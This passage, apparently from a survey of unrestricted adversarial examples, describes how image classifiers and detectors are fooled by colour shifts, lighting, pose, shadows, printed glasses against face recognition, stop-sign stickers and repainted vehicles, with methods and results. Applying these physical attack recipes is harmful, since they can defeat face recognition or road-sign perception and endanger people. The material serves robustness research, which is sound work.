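Liu and colleagues, whose human study was unfavourable to stAdv, proposed restricting the flow to the main object. A separate network marks the most eye-catching part of the picture, and the search warps only that part, within a very small cap. If the search fails after a set number of steps, it enlarges the region and adjusts the cap. The method fooled each of five ImageNet networks on at least 99.86% of images, and people judged 89% of the results to be unmodified. Two of the five networks were transformers, a newer type than those in the 2018 tests. Plain stAdv fooled all five on every image, so the transformers were no more resistant to it.

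This method changes both the region and the cap until the attack works, so it finds inconspicuous examples but can't compare classifiers at a fixed budget. Testers still use Elastic, which allows that comparison. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies classifiers that face new attacks over time, and its experiments include Elastic alongside attacks called Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope.

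## Changing colour, texture, lighting and viewpoint

Semantic perturbations change a meaningful property of an image, such as its hue, the direction of the light or the angle of the camera, and are supposed to leave the correct label the same. Failures are easy to describe because these properties have familiar names, whereas a single number in a flow field means little. An engineer can do more with "it errs when the bus is on its side" than with a list of displacements. With colour, however, it is not always clear that the correct label stays the same.

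### Turning the colour wheel

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, use only two parameters. They describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which runs from 0 at red through green and blue to 1, where it is red again. Saturation is colourfulness and is zero for grey. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount $\delta_H$ and the saturation by $\delta_S$, and leaves the value alone:

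$$x'_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x'_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x'_V = x_V.$$

A red pixel with values (200, 50, 50), on the scale from 0 to 255, has a hue of 0. Shifting the hue by one third turns it into the green (50, 200, 50). This changes two of its three channels by 150 levels, where the usual $L_\infty$ budget is 8. The outlines of the object remain, but its shading changes somewhat because the shift preserves value but not perceived brightness. In a standard black-and-white conversion, the red pixel would have a grey level of 95 and the green one 138.

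The random search makes up to 1,000 attempts per picture and needs only the classifier's labels. It can use any hue from the start, but the range for saturation begins at zero and widens with every attempt, so natural-looking colours come first. On CIFAR-10 the search cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first attempt, which changes only the hue, fooled that network on more than 14% of pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network, adversarially trained on pixel changes, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on randomly colour-shifted pictures raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 3.7 points.

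Hosseini and Poovendran justify the attack with the "shape bias", a finding that people name new objects by shape more than by size or texture. They extend this to colour without asking anyone to label the recoloured pictures. Some of these look very odd, such as the green skies and purple fields of grass mentioned in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019).

### One function for every colour

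Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, recolours an image by applying the same function $f$ to every pixel's colour. Pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, so the attack can't add speckled noise to a plain wall.

To make $f$ flexible, they place a grid of points $g_j$ in the three-dimensional space of colours and let the attacker choose the new colour $\theta_j$ for each point. A colour between grid points gets a blend of the eight around it, just as a flow field blends four pixels. The search minimises

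$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_j \sum_{k \in N(j)} \big\| (\theta_j - g_j) - (\theta_k - g_k) \big\|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad |\theta_j - g_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ on each axis.}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is Carlini and Wagner's loss. The second term is stAdv's smoothness penalty, applied to neighbours in colour space instead of neighbouring pixels, so that similar colours change in similar ways. ReColorAdv also caps the size of the changes, which the search enforces by clipping.

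With red, green and blue as the axes, the cap on each is 0.1, or about 25 levels. The red pixel from before could become a duller red, roughly (175, 75, 75), but never green. Laidlaw and Feizi prefer the CIELUV colour space, which separates brightness (L) from colour (U and V) and where colours an equal distance apart look about equally different. They cap the change at 0.06 of each axis. Their scaling formula turns this into 6 units of L and 12 each of U and V, but they write 3 for U and V in the text, so anyone repeating the test should state the limit in units.

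The CIELUV grid has 16 by 32 by 32 points with three numbers each, so there are 49,152 numbers to choose, sixteen times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has pixel values. Many of these numbers have no effect because no pixel in the picture has a colour near their grid point. Laidlaw and Feizi ran 300 gradient steps per picture and kept the best result. The table gives the percentage accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks that they trained and tested on different attacks. TRADES is another form of adversarial training on pixel changes.

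| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixels, 8/255 | stAdv | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| On ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| On pixel changes | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| On stAdv | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

Oddly, the network trained on pixel changes withstood ReColorAdv better than the network trained on ReColorAdv itself. The pixel-trained network kept 74.9% accuracy against the weaker RGB version of the attack. Pixel training had given almost no protection against hue shifts, and the size of the change probably explains the difference, as with flow fields.

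The combined attack can produce images that none of its parts can produce alone. For example, a recolouring function can darken a whole photograph by 10% and a pixel attack can then brighten a single pixel by 8 levels, but neither attack could make both changes by itself. Combined attacks also need longer searches. One network, trained on recolouring and pixel changes together, seemed to keep 14.9% accuracy against that combination when the attack ran for 100 steps, but it kept only 5.2% when the attack ran for 300.

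### Photo filters

Photo editors have a tool called a curve, which maps each input brightness to an output brightness. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, let the attacker draw it. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal pieces and give piece $i$ a rise of $\theta_i$. A pixel value $x$ in piece $k$ becomes

$$F(x) = \sum_{i<k} \theta_i + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \theta_i = 1.$$

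With four pieces that rise by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a value of 0.6 lies in the third piece and becomes $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, so the filter darkens the midtones. If every $\theta_i$ is $1/K$, the filter changes nothing. The attack uses 64 pieces and adds the penalty $5\sum_i(\theta_i - 1/K)^2$ to Carlini and Wagner's loss, with no hard limit. It runs for up to 500 gradient steps, which takes about two seconds per picture.

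Zhao and colleagues count $K$ parameters in total. If this means that red, green and blue share one curve, the filter is much more limited than a hue shift. A shared rising curve never reverses the order of a pixel's colour values, so grey stays grey and a red pixel can't turn green.

The filter fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, on 93.2% of pictures from an ImageNet-style contest set. The largest pixel change in each picture averaged 46 levels. The same pictures fooled four other networks 12% to 41% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for pixel attacks. This comparison favours the filter, because two of the three pixel attacks could change each pixel by at most 2 levels. A version of ReColorAdv with a looser cap transferred nearly as well (11% to 31%), but its largest changes averaged 97 levels. Zhao and colleagues also attacked networks that recognise private places in photos such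 as holiday snaps. The attacker in this case is a user who wants to post a picture without revealing the kind of place it shows.

### Recolouring and retexturing by neural network

An attack can also keep colours believable by using a network trained on photographs to choose them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduces a colour attack, cAdv, that first removes the colour from the picture. A published colourisation network then puts colour back, guided by hints, which are small patches of colour at marked positions. The attacker uses gradient steps to change the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the target label and its confidence settles.

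When Bhattad and colleagues changed the colourisation network's own parameters instead, the resulting images looked unnatural but showed which colours the classifier associated with each class. To get a car classified as a tench, a freshwater fish, the attack turned the grey road blue. When the target class was golf cart, it turned images green, presumably because golf carts usually stand on grass.

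Their texture attack, tAdv, borrows from a photograph of the target class, choosing the one that another network finds most similar to the picture under attack. It describes texture by a table of products,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p f_i(p)\, f'_j(p),$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are features from two adjacent layers of that network and the sum runs over all positions $p$. The table records which features occur together and ignores where they occur. The search brings the picture's table closer to the borrowed one while raising the score of the target class. It has no size limit at all. Bhattad and colleagues just stop after 14 steps of the L-BFGS solver, or three rounds of 14, because longer runs turn photographs into paintings.

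Both attacks made three ImageNet networks predict the chosen class on about 98% of pictures or more. In the same tests, Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue shifts succeeded on 1.2%, because two parameters give little control over which of 1,000 classes the network predicts.

Bhattad and colleagues transferred both attacks to a larger network. Adversarial training reduced the rate at which recoloured pictures fooled this network only slightly, from 14.1% to 12.5%, but reduced the rate for retextured pictures from 10.9% to 2.1%. Texture changes are fine-grained, like the pixel noise in adversarial training, while recolouring changes large areas smoothly. In three-second comparisons, people chose the recoloured picture over the original as more realistic 47% of the time. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the recolouring attack, cAdv, sometimes leaves visible colour stains.

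### Warping only the colour

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) applies the flow fields of stAdv only to colour. The attack splits the picture into brightness (Y) and two colour channels (U and V), warps the colour channels and recombines them with the unchanged brightness. A red ball on a lawn may pick up some green at its edge, but its outline stays sharp. The attack has no smoothness penalty. One version leaves the flow unlimited, and a "subpixel" version keeps the horizontal and vertical parts of every displacement below one pixel.

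The idea comes from image compression, which discards colour detail first because people see fine detail mostly in brightness. Laidlaw and Feizi, however, say that changes in brightness are less noticeable than changes in colour. The claims probably differ because the first is about fine detail and the second is about shifting a whole region at once.

The unlimited version fooled networks on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 96.1% of ImageNet-style ones, and the subpixel version on 88.8% and 86.8%. These rates exclude pictures that were not colourful enough, about a tenth to a seventh of them. The attack has no effect on a completely grey picture. Aydin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which of the two datasets they used for targeted attacks.

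In a viewer study, 77 people compared pictures side by side with no time limit. They called the chroma-shifted picture the same as the original 77.5% of the time, and the stAdv picture 50.5% of the time. They called two identical copies the same only 87.0% of the time, so the chroma-shifted pictures came fairly close to the best possible result.

The unlimited attack succeeded on 67% of pictures against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with PGD, while stAdv succeeded on only 27%. The stAdv figure looks too low, because stAdv left a network adversarially trained on pixel changes with 16% accuracy in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests. Aydin and colleagues' search for stAdv examples was probably weaker.

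Converting every picture to grey before classifying it should stop this attack almost completely, because the attack leaves brightness unchanged. But an attacker who knows about the defence will change the brightness too. ReColorAdv already does so, and it reduced the accuracy of a network that Laidlaw and Feizi had trained on grey pictures from 88.3% to 4.1%. Aydin and colleagues instead object that converting to grey lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.7% to 86.3%. That objection is weaker, because 86.3% is still much better than the roughly 2% that their attack leaves.

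### When the colour decides the label

Colour attacks are valid only where colour doesn't determine the correct label. For example, if a classifier sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe, shifting the hue of a ripe tomato by a third of the colour wheel turns it green, so "unripe" becomes the correct label.

This is rarely a problem for CIFAR-10. Its classes are vehicles and animals, none of which is defined by colour, and the network trained on grey pictures lost only about four points of ordinary accuracy. The problem is more likely with ImageNet, which has separate classes for lemons, oranges and Granny Smith apples.

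Hosseini and Poovendran answer the objection in their definition, which counts a recoloured picture only if a person would still give it the original label, but their search never checks this. ReColorAdv's cap is a better answer because a small colour change rarely makes a ripe fruit look unripe, though it can still change the correct label for fruit that is nearly ripe.

Bhattad and colleagues use the most elaborate method. They sort the picture's colours into eight groups and measure the colourisation network's confidence in each. They then place 50 hints of the original colours in the four highest-confidence groups, which keeps those colours roughly the same. A road stays grey because roads are nearly always grey, while an umbrella can be any colour, so its colour can change. *ColorFool* (2019) similarly protects regions where people are sensitive to colour, such as a person in the picture.

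These rules keep the picture believable, but they don't ensure that its correct label stays the same. In a grey photograph, a ripe tomato can look just like an unripe one. The colourisation network would be unsure of the tomato's colour, so Bhattad and colleagues' rule would let the attacker change it. The same rule would keep a road grey, even though the road's colour doesn't affect whether the picture shows a car. For a task like sorting fruit, the tester has to exclude the classes that depend on colour, limit the colour change so that it can't turn one class into another, or have people label the results.

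### Moving the light

All the attacks so far start from a finished picture. A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene's shapes, materials, lights and camera, and an attacker can change that description instead. If the renderer is differentiable, the attacker can use the chain rule to turn the gradient with respect to the pixels into a gradient with respect to parts of the scene, such as the lights.

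Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a renderer for this purpose. They describe the light arriving from all directions with 49 numbers per colour channel. These are the coefficients of spherical harmonics, smooth patterns on a sphere that work much like sine waves on a line. Because so few coefficients can describe only broad patches of light, the attacker can't project a fine pattern onto the object. An attack usually took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds. In one example, changing the light made an ImageNet network label a T-shirt "miniskirt".

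The same renderer can also change an object's shape, by moving the more than 10,000 corner points of its surface by tiny amounts. Changes to shape worked much less well than changes to lighting when the camera moved. Liu and colleagues optimised each attack on five views of an object, then tested it on other views that the network had previously labelled correctly. The altered lighting fooled the network on 64.2% of these views, and the altered shape on only 3.6%.

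For speed, the renderer assumes that every surface is matt, that every light source is far away, and that light travels straight from the source to the object and then to the camera. Its derivatives also do not account for one surface hiding another as it moves, so they are valid only for very small movements. Several of these assumptions fail for a scene such as a glossy car beside a shop window.

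To test whether rendered attacks are relevant to real photographs, Liu and colleagues photographed oranges under patterns of light from a projector. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 in the usual way recognised only 4.6% of the 500 photographs. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting raised it to 65.8%. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures stayed at about 77%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only oranges photographed in one laboratory.

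### Turning the object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers by moving a whole object without changing its shape, using three parameters for rotation and three for position. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models, mostly of things found on roads, and kept the 30 that looked most realistic. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.2% of the renders from common viewpoints, slightly more than its score on real ImageNet photographs, so poor rendering can't explain most of the errors the attack found.

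With random rotations and positions, the median accuracy per object was 3.09%. This figure is hard to interpret because the random poses include buses that are tiny in the distance or too close to fit in the frame, and Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how many of the poses a person could recognise. They themselves call classifying an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Their more informative test started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. For a typical object, the smallest rotation that caused an error was only 8 to 10 degrees.

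They also compared three ways of searching for a pose that produces a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded 78% of the time. A gradient search through a differentiable renderer succeeded 32% of the time, but that renderer also produced poorer images, so the comparison isn't exact. The best method, at 92%, started from the best random pose and estimated the gradient by moving each parameter slightly in both directions and rendering the scene again. This takes little computation with a handful of parameters but far too much with thousands. The result also refines the lesson of Engstrom and colleagues' rotations by showing that a local search can work in a space with many peaks if a random search first finds a good starting point.

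Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, a median of more than 99% also fooled two other ImageNet networks. A plausible cause is that all three were trained on the same photographs, and people tend to photograph a bus from the front or side, standing on its wheels.

### Searching for viewpoints of real objects

These methods need a three-dimensional model of the object, which usually isn't available for a particular real object, such as a mug on someone's desk. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) builds one from about 100 pictures with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the colour and density at every point in space and can then draw the object from new angles. The attacker chooses three angles and three shifts for the camera, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable.

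Nobody can hold a real camera at exactly the computed angle, so Dong and colleagues look for a whole region of bad viewpoints. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p),$$

where $R(v)$ is the picture from viewpoint $v$, $p$ is a bell-shaped distribution over viewpoints and the entropy $H(p)$ rewards a wide one. Computing gradients through the renderer would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one 400 by 400 picture. Instead they draw 50 viewpoints, render them, shift the distribution towards those with the highest loss, and repeat this 100 times.

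They tested it on 100 digital objects, for which they could compare the neural copy with the original. The most effective viewpoint fooled a ResNet-50 on 98% of the neural copies and 91% of the originals. When the camera could only slide and not turn, the rates were 67% and 46%, so nearly a third of the successes on the copies did not carry over to the originals, presumably because flaws in the copies had caused the errors.

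*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single bell shape with a mixture of up to 15, because an object can have several separate regions of viewpoints where the classifier fails. It also used the attack for training. Alcorn and colleagues had tried adversarial training with their 30 objects. Their network learned those objects but still misclassified 89.2% of random poses of new ones. Ruan and colleagues used 900 objects and did much better on objects held out of training. A ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 9.0% to 59.6%, compared with 33.5% for training on random viewpoints.

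They also published ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 pictures from adversarial viewpoints. The best of 40 existing networks scored 29.4% on it, and their own network scored 75.5%. However, the set appears to use the same 1,000 objects as their training data, so their network had probably seen most of those objects before.

The gains were far smaller on photographs and videos of real objects. The trained ResNet-50 improved from 76.3% to 76.7% on shoes, from 38.8% to 39.8% on chairs and, in the best case, from 81.4% to 86.9% on cameras. These images don't come from the worst viewpoints, so there was less room for improvement. Part of what the network learned may also apply only to rendered objects.

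## Disguising a visible change as something ordinary

A hue shift or a new viewpoint changes a whole picture or object. An attacker can instead leave most of the scene alone and make one visible change that people take for something ordinary, such as graffiti on a road sign or a garish pair of glasses. People may notice the change as long as it doesn't make them suspicious, which is Gilmer and colleagues' requirement for non-suspicious inputs.

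An attacker who can only change what is in front of the camera has little choice but to make the change visible. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) began by digitally altering photographs to fool face recognition. Changing the pixels of the face by an average of 1.7 levels out of 255 was enough to hide a person's identity or give them someone else's. But printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by 22.9 levels on average, so a change that faint would disappear in the printing error. A larger change survives, and if it looks innocent, like a pair of odd glasses, the wearer can plausibly blame the software for any mistake.

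### Three limits in place of one

A norm ball limits how large a change may be. A disguise can be large, but it has to lie in a particular place, look like a particular thing, and keep working when the camera moves or the light changes. Most of the attacks in this family solve some version of

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\big[L(v(x + M \odot \delta),\, t)\big] + \lambda\, D(M \odot \delta).$$

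The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the picture and 0 everywhere else, so it can confine the change $\delta$ to the frame of a pair of glasses. The penalty $D$ grows as the change looks less like the intended disguise. $L$ is the loss for the target class $t$, so the attacker wants it to be low. Each $v$ is a random view of the altered object, perhaps turned by a few degrees, blurred and slightly darker, drawn from the distribution $V$.

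Averaging the loss over random views is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed it for physical objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, and testers also use it against randomised defences. At every step the attacker draws a few views, computes the gradient through each and moves along the average, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. A view can also be a rendering of a three-dimensional object. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Athalye and colleagues used this to find a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle that caused a classifier to label the turtle a rifle from most angles.

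The result depends on how well $V$ covers real viewing conditions. A pattern that the attacker optimised over rotations and brightness may well fail in rain or behind a dirty lens.

### Glasses that confuse face recognition

Sharif and colleagues confined the change to the front of a pair of thick-rimmed glasses, which covers about 6.5% of the picture. They wanted neither a person in the room nor a guard watching the camera feed to notice the attack. They optimised one colour pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting and tilting the frames slightly at each step. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and total variation, here a sum of the differences between neighbouring pixel values.

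In digital tests, adding the frames alone was enough to avoid recognition in every attempt. Attempts to pass as a randomly chosen other person also always succeeded, except against a network trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities, where 91.67% did. Three of the researchers then wore printed versions in front of a camera. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each attack worked. The last column counts only successes in which the network's confidence also cleared a threshold.

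| Network knows | Wearer | Not recognised | Taken for the target | Taken for the target, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| 10 people | B | 97.2 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 people | C | 80.0 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 143 people | A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 143 people | B | 100 | 16.2 | 0 |
| 143 people | C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Avoiding recognition is easier than impersonation, and a confidence threshold blocks many impersonation attempts. The test conditions favored the attacker, with a room without outside windows, a fixed distance, a neutral expression and only slight changes of pose. These conditions are similar to those at a door with a face scanner, but very different from those on a street.

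Wearer C's row for the smaller network shows that the limits conflict. With the standard frames, C never escaped recognition by that network. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network associated glasses with C, the only person in its training data who wore them. Frames covering 10% of the picture worked in 80% of photographs but were more conspicuous. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues' *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019) reports a later design that improved on earlier attacks in both robustness and inconspicuousness.

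### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known disguise is a set of black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used the general recipe to design the stickers. Their random views included real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because computer-made transformations can miss physical effects. Their $D$ measures only the size of the change and whether a printer can reproduce its colours, so the resemblance to graffiti comes entirely from the mask, which they shaped like lettering in one version and like abstract art in another.

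The abstract version made a classifier label the stop sign "speed limit 45" in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. People usually quote these figures, but the laboratory set was only 15 photographs, one for each combination of distance and angle, and the wrong label's narrowest lead over "stop" was 37% to 31%. The car drove straight towards the sign at no more than 20 miles an hour. The classifier was a small network that distinguished 17 kinds of sign, with 91% accuracy on its own test set.

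The lettering version, which imitates graffiti more directly, did worse, producing the target label in 10 of the 15 photographs. In the other five, all taken from ten feet away or less, the classifier's output was "stop" four times and "yield" once.

Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the search. When they cropped at random instead, the abstract stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time and some wrong label about 90%. A real car has to find the sign before it can classify it. It does this with an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things it recognises. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test in which these sign stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues reply that an improved version did fool one.

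The experiment shows that a few visible stickers can control a small classifier's output from many viewing positions, but it does not show that they would control a car. Gilmer and colleagues' objection that an attacker could simply knock the sign over still applies, although a repair crew is more likely to fix a fallen sign than a scribbled one.

### Borrowing the look of a stain

Eykholt and colleagues had to draw their disguise by hand. AdvCam, from Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, copies it from a photograph. The attacker marks a region, supplies a picture of rust, snow or tree bark, and minimises

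$$L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{content}} + L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The style loss compares texture tables like those in Bhattad and colleagues' attack, and is small when the region's texture matches that of the supplied picture. The content loss keeps the features in the network's deeper layers close to those of the original, so that a sign still looks like a sign. The smoothness loss is the total variation of the pixel values. The adversarial loss is based on cross-entropy and pushes the label towards the target. Duan and colleagues raise $\lambda$ in steps from 1,000 to 10,000 until the label changes. This is the penalty formulation again, with no limit on the size of the change inside the region.

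They also replace the average loss over random views with the loss in the worst view. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 95% in two views and 22% in a third, while another gives it 55% in all three. The average cross-entropy is about 0.54 for the first pattern and 0.60 for the second, so an attacker who minimises the average loss prefers the first, although it probably fails in the third view. An attacker who minimises the worst loss prefers the second. The first pattern would still work against a car that takes a majority vote over several frames, but the second is more reliable against a camera that takes one picture.

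The changed region doesn't have to touch the object. Changing the price tag next to a revolver made a network label the picture "toilet tissue", and changing the posters on a wall behind a parked minivan produced the label "traffic light".

Unlike most researchers working on disguises, Duan and colleagues had people judge the images. In their study, 130 online workers labelled single images as "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They judged 80.7% of the AdvCam images natural and realistic, compared with 77.3% of images with PGD noise of up to 16/255 and 19.0% of images with a conventional adversarial patch, which is a brightly coloured square or disc with no disguise. The gap between AdvCam and PGD is small enough to be due to chance, and Duan and colleagues claim only that the two are about equally stealthy.

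The 80.7% is hard to interpret without a score for unaltered photographs. If the workers accepted 82% of those, the disguise was nearly perfect, but if they accepted 99%, it failed in roughly one picture in five. The style pictures in this test also came from the same class as the object, so a backpack took on the texture of another backpack, and the workers didn't rate the stained and snowy road signs that illustrate the method.

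For the physical version, Duan and colleagues printed the patterns and photographed them from various angles and distances. In one test, they tried to make the network see a "street sign" in a printed pattern, which AdvCam disguised as wood texture. PGD noise worked only when raised to 128/255, where it was obvious. In another, they tried to get a jersey labelled "Irish terrier", and PGD failed even at that strength. AdvCam succeeded in both tests. Duan and colleagues show successful photographs but don't say what share of attempts succeeded, so we can't compare AdvCam's strength with that of the stop-sign stickers.

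### A shadow in the right place

A shadow may be the most ordinary disguise. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) let the attacker darken one triangle on a road sign. They measured real shadows in 400 photographs and found that a shadow reduces lightness to 43% of its original value on average and hardly changes the two colour channels, so the simulated shadow multiplies lightness by $k = 0.43$ and leaves colour unchanged. The attacker chooses only the six coordinates of the triangle's corners.

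Gradients are of little use here because each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. Moving a corner slightly usually changes nothing, but the output jumps when an edge crosses a pixel. Zhong and colleagues tried to estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs, but the estimates exploded or vanished, so they used particle swarm optimisation instead. The search keeps a population of candidate triangles, and each moves partly towards its own best position so far and partly towards the best position in the whole population so far. The search stops when the label changes, and restarts from new random triangles up to four times if it gets stuck. Engstrom and colleagues' rotations also showed that sampling widely can work when gradient steps fail.

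The search needs only the classifier's confidence scores. It fooled one small road-sign network on 98.23% of test images, after about 91 queries on average, and another on 90.47%, after about 127. Fainter shadows ($k = 0.7$) lowered the success rates to 73% and 67%. Shapes with nine corners raised the success rates to 99.6% and 97.6%, but Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because complicated shadows look unnatural.

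For the physical tests, they averaged over ten random views, including random values of $k$. In sunlight, a shadow on a "speed limit 25" sign caused errors in all 220 video frames, 95.9% of which were labelled "speed limit 35". Someone again marked the sign by hand in each frame. The attack also needs a single strong light, and the shadow shifts as the sun moves. In a simulation with eight signs and a fixed obstacle, the errors lasted from under a minute to several minutes.

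Training on randomly placed shadows helped but did not solve the problem. The share of images on which the attack failed rose from 1.7% to 40.9% for the first network and from 9.5% to 25.6% for the second, while accuracy on unaltered signs fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues used random shadows because running the full search on every training image would take too long. Worst-of-10 training, which worked well for rotations, is an obvious next thing to try.

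### Repainting a vehicle with an image editor

Newer models are also vulnerable to this kind of change. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion-based image editor to repaint the vehicle in a photograph. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, while the other copies something that belongs in the scene, such as sky for an aeroplane or grass for a car on a country road, so the same paint can work in more than one place. The editor first learns to transfer the style while preserving the vehicle's pattern of light and dark. Training then adds a loss that falls when a detector mistakes the vehicle for background.

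They score detectors by average precision, reported here as a percentage. It rises as a detector finds more of the vehicles with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Faster-RCNN is an older convolutional detector, and ViTDet is built on a transformer.

| Photographs | Detector | Unaltered | AdvCam | Painted like surroundings | Painted like scene |
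|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | Faster-RCNN | 98.3 | 88.6–90.5 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Aerial | ViTDet | 97.8 | 80.8–84.1 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Ground | Faster-RCNN | 85.6 | 64.7–66.4 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| Ground | ViTDet | 91.4 | 68.3–70.5 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

The transformer was no safer than the older design. The repainted pictures also caused errors in models that the editor had not used. Multimodal language models, which accept images along with text, correctly judged whether an aerial photograph contained a vehicle 96.3% of the time before the repainting and about 11% of the time after it. On ground photographs, their accuracy fell from 87.5% to about 32%.

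Some of these results may not count as attacks, though. A disguise should hide the change and leave the object recognisable, whereas camouflage hides the object itself. If people also struggle to see a boat painted like water, a detector that misses it is making the same mistake they would. Part of the effect comes from the camouflage alone, because the detectors scored between 52.9% and 92.4% with the adversarial loss removed. The outlines mostly survive, and a standard measure of structural similarity stayed at about 0.84 or 0.85 on ground photographs, where 1 means identical. But Fang and colleagues never asked anyone to find the vehicles. In their main survey, a box marked the vehicle's position and raters picked the edit that best matched the reference area. They chose the new method 53.1% of the time for surroundings and 85.3% for scenes, but a car that closely matches a tree's texture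 could still look out of place in a car park.

A small physical test projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models in near darkness, conditions far from those of a painted truck. All 15 cases counted as successes, but the criterion was lenient. On the ground scenes, a detection counted only if its confidence was above 0.806, and some of the "missed" vehicles may have scored as high as 0.7.

### Patches that explain the mistake

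Unlike the studies so far, which use a disguise to keep people from noticing an error, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use one to help people understand it. Pixel noise that makes a network label a bee as a fly reveals almost nothing about why the network errs. If a recognisable object caused the same error, a person could describe the weakness and check it.

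To get recognisable objects, they search over the latents of an image generator called BigGAN instead of over pixels. Latents are the numbers that pass between the generator's layers as it builds a picture. Changing them tends to produce a shape or a texture, because the remaining layers still turn them into parts of a picture. In the simplest and most successful version, the generator draws a square patch, and the software pastes it over a sixteenth of a photograph. Gradients run from the classifier's output back through the pasted picture and the generator to the latents. The loss is averaged over many photographs, positions and random views, so one patch has to work in nearly all of them.

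Nothing in this prevents the search from simply drawing the target class. A patch showing a fly would be a poor explanation of why the network sees flies. Casper and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the patch $p$ viewed by itself:

$$R(p) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(p) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{fake}}(p) + \lambda_3 H(p) - \lambda_4 L(p, t).$$

$\mathrm{TV}$ is total variation, which penalizes speckle. $L_{\text{fake}}$ is high when a discriminator, a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, classifies the patch as generated. The last two terms come from a second classifier. The entropy $H$ is low when that classifier gives a high probability to any one class, and $L(p,t)$ is its cross-entropy for the target class. $L(p,t)$ is 0.69 if the second classifier gives the target a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%. Because this term has a minus sign, the search lowers the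 penalty by making the patch look less like the target. Together, the terms favor a patch that looks real and clearly resembles any one class other than the target.

The second classifier was adversarially trained, which made the patches easier for people to interpret. With an ordinary network, patterns that mean nothing to a person would presumably produce the desired output more easily.

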